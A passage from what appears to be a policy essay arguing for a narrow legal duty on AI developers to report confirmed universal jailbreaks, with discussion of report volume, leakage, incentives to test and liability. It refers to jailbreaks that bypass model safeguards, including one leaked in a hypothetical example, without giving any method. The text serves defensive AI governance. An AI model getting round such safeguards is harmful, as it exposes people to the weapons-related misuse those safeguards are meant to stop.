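The best argument for requiring developers to report earlier is that a report made after an attack can't help prevent it. If the developer in the example had told officials in February, officials would have had a month before the leak to test the jailbreak, warn hospitals or ask for tighter access. The New York State Senate justifies incident reporting partly by the need to tell authorities promptly about "ongoing and emerging risks", but a threshold of more than 50 casualties is poorly suited to emerging risks. Disasters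 that large should also be rare, so the states may receive too few reports to learn from.

One objection to a broad reporting duty is the number of reports it would produce. 0DIN found that 91 of its known techniques worked on Claude Opus 4.8. If five developers each had to report 91 techniques for each of four models a year, officials would receive 1,820 reports annually. At four hours per report, assessing them would take about four full-time staff. A government could afford that, but most reports would concern minor jailbreaks, and a serious one might wait weeks to be assessed. Limiting the duty to universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous domains would avoid most of this work.

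Reports can also leak. The California Legislature kept incident reports out of public records because, it reasoned, disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response. In the example, a duty modelled on the existing rules would require the developer to report the weakness to the AI Office, one office each in California and New York, and two in Illinois, and some of these offices can share reports with other agencies. But the state incident reports need only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether the event involved internal use. A similar report for jailbreaks could include the effort needed and leave out the method, though knowing the effort alone may encourage some attackers.

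The most difficult objection to requiring developers to report known weaknesses is that it penalizes them for looking. Suppose one company tests its model for 3,000 hours and reports six universal jailbreaks, while another tests for 30 hours and finds none. The first company looks worse although it may well be safer, and its managers may decide to test less next year. The AI Act reduces this problem by requiring adversarial testing, but developers can meet that requirement with different amounts of effort. They should have to report how many hours they searched along with what they found, so that officials don't assume a safeguard is strong when it was only tested briefly.

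Assurances about liability could help too. act legal notes that the Commission doesn't treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. For weaknesses found before any harm, legislators could go further by penalising developers for hiding a weakness but not for finding one. Victims should still be able to sue a developer that reported a jailbreak and then did nothing about it.

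These drawbacks justify a narrow reporting duty, but not the current lack of any duty. The law could require developers to report a confirmed universal jailbreak for weapons of mass harm within 15 days, stating how much effort it took and which attacker the safeguard was meant to stop. If the technique leaked, they would have to report again within 72 hours. The duty should apply whether or not the developer considers the weakness residual. Otherwise, developers could avoid reporting a jailbreak by assuming a weaker attacker.
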